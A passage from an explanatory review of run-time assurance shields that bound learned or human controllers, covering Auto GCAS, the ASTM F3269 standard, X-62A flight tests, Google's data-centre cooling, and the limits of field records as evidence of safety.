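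The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated its figures. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions, but a count of saves can't confirm that figure because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

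The jet that crashed in Michigan did not have Auto GCAS, so the accident was not a failure of that system. It had a simpler function that warns the pilot when the aircraft's height above the ground falls to what a 4 g pull-up would need, plus a buffer. It relies on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which can't track the ground at extreme angles. The pilot had become disoriented at night in cloud, and the jet banked by as much as 135 degrees and ended in a nearly vertical dive. The investigators concluded that no warning would have sounded, so the accident shows what can happen outside a monitor's range.

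### A standard for run-time assurance

Engineers can look for such gaps before an aircraft flies. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) describes how to put a shield around a function that has not gone through the usual aerospace checks, such as a neural network. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. One appendix uses ground-collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the "unassured function".

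The design resembles the Simplex architecture, with an added component that checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. It has an outer boundary that the aircraft must never cross and an inner boundary at which the fallback takes over. Suppose a drone must stay above 50 metres and its fallback takes over at 70. The shield is still working as intended if the drone drops to 60 metres, but it has failed if the drone drops to 49. The designer has to set the boundaries far enough apart to allow for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

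The standard defines the shield's coverage as

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each F is the set of situations in which engineers have shown that one fallback works, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. To be covered, a situation must be in at least one F and at least one M. The Michigan crash shows why both are needed. At one point in the dive, an immediate hard pull could still have saved the jet, but the warning function could not detect the danger. ASTM requires designers to use the shield only in situations it covers.

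ASTM also recommends that designers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and guard against rapid switching between the two controllers. It warns against using a shield to make up for a badly designed task function. Engineers who follow the standard can update the task function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Following the standard doesn't prove that an aircraft is safe, since safety still depends on the limits, models and tests that the designers choose.

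### Learned policies on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. Its main protection is a set of "safety trips" that, according to the aviation news service The Air Current, engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged for flights with learned policies. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says the situation still seems to get worse at first after a trip, then slowly improves.

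Learned policies first flew the X-62 VISTA in December 2022. The U.S. defence research agency DARPA (2023) reports that four teams flew different algorithms with a safety pilot on board. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) counts 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips sped up the work, because engineers could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

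In 2023 the learned policies fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. During these fights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. That switch is separate from the automatic trips, and Kohler does not report how often the trips acted. Shield AI supplied one of the agents. Its *Autonomy for the World* describes further written rules for breaking off a fight, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, and gives the aim as "near-zero" safety violations.

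In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its own AI had directly controlled the aircraft in a missile-evasion test. The company trained the agents on billions of simulated missions, and student test pilots flew them through more than 100 test points. Algorithms monitored whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation, and a pilot could disengage the AI at any time. The Aviationist's account is based on a company press release and doesn't give the number of overrides or disengagements.

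These flights had several layers of protection, so the lack of accidents doesn't show that any one layer works. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes such layers for a proposed test of a neural network flying in formation with another aircraft. Run-time assurance prevents collisions, a safety pilot watches and can take over, and the aircraft stay far enough apart to give the pilot time to do so. The engineers also plan every scenario and simulate it before the flight.

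### A pilot who tries to break the limits

The most detailed flight results from the X-62A come from a shield applied to a human pilot's commands. Singletary and colleagues tested their blending shield at 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. They hand-coded limits on altitude, g-force and position, then told the pilot to try to break them. This is a much harder test than ordinary flying, because the pilot, who takes the place of the task policy, is working against the shield.

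In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft crossed neither. The fallback never took full control, and the pilot quickly regained authority when turning away from a limit. In another test, the pilot flew straight at the edge of the permitted airspace. The shield banked the jet until it flew parallel to the edge, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side.

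Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The shield kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the force measured on the jet sometimes went past the limit by a fraction of a g. The researchers attribute this to their simple model of how the aircraft responds to a command, and suggest adding a safety margin or using a more detailed model.

The shield also began to act rather far above the floor, and the jet bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Giving the fallback more control near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but the researchers chose to leave the pilot more authority.

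*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related shield on this aircraft in simulation, using a model built from X-62A flight data. The shield supervised a neural network task policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it prevented violations after the researchers had tuned its parameters. The two studies make it plausible that such a shield would work over a learned policy in flight, but neither tested that combination.

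### Cooling Google's data centres

Learned policies also control industrial equipment within hand-written limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google let a system developed with DeepMind run the cooling in several data centres. The previous system only recommended settings, which people then had to check and apply.

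Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system discards combinations with low-confidence predictions. From the settings that meet safety constraints written by the data centre's operators, it then chooses those predicted to use the least energy. This first safety check works like masking. The data centre's control system then checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them.

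The fallback is the set of rules that would normally run the cooling, and operators can return to it smoothly at any time. It is convenient because engineers already know how to run a plant with it, but many robots have no such alternative controller.

Google also restricted the learned controller to a narrower range of settings than was available, accepting smaller savings for more safety. The energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% below it after nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% from the earlier recommendations. The narrower limits may explain part of that gap, but so could differences in sites, seasons or equipment, which could also affect the comparison with the historical baseline.

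Gasparik and colleagues show that a learned controller can save energy within written limits, but they do not report how often the system rejected its actions or returned to the old rules.

### Why field records can't give a success rate

Hamilton and colleagues could test their spacecraft with the shield on and off because it was simulated, but nobody can switch off Auto GCAS during a real dive to see whether the pilot would have recovered. Comparing crash counts from different periods is weaker evidence, because other things change too. There were 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, but a later drop in crashes could also come from better training, different missions or fewer flying hours. A fair comparison would need crash rates per flying hour for similar jets with and without the system.

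Individual records can still be convincing. When a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive with a few seconds left, a crash is by far the most likely outcome without an override, so it is reasonable to conclude that Auto GCAS has saved lives. Calculating its success rate also requires knowing how many crashes it failed to prevent. With 12 jets saved, the rate would be 100% if the system missed none and 75% if it missed four.

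Rare events cause a similar problem for the X-62A. Kohler reports 21 test flights in the dogfighting programme. Even if no safety pilot had used the switch during those flights, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% per flight under the 3/n rule. The rule also assumes that every flight tested the same system, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the programme.

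The count of Auto GCAS saves leaves out near misses in which the pilot pulls up half a second before the system would have acted. It also leaves out needless overrides that cause no damage. On the X-62A, an automatic safety trip would be a success for the shield but might reveal a fault in the learned policy. Outsiders can't calculate an intervention rate without knowing how many trips occurred and how much flying time passed between them.

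Operators also decide much of what the public learns. The Air Force publishes investigation reports on fatal crashes, but it disclosed the details of a June 2020 F-22 save only later, according to The EurAsian Times. Companies have a commercial reason to announce successful tests and energy savings. A more useful record would list every override, its cause and the total time under learned control. A cooling system that acts every five minutes makes more than 8,000 decisions a month, which could be used to estimate how often the written limits take effect.
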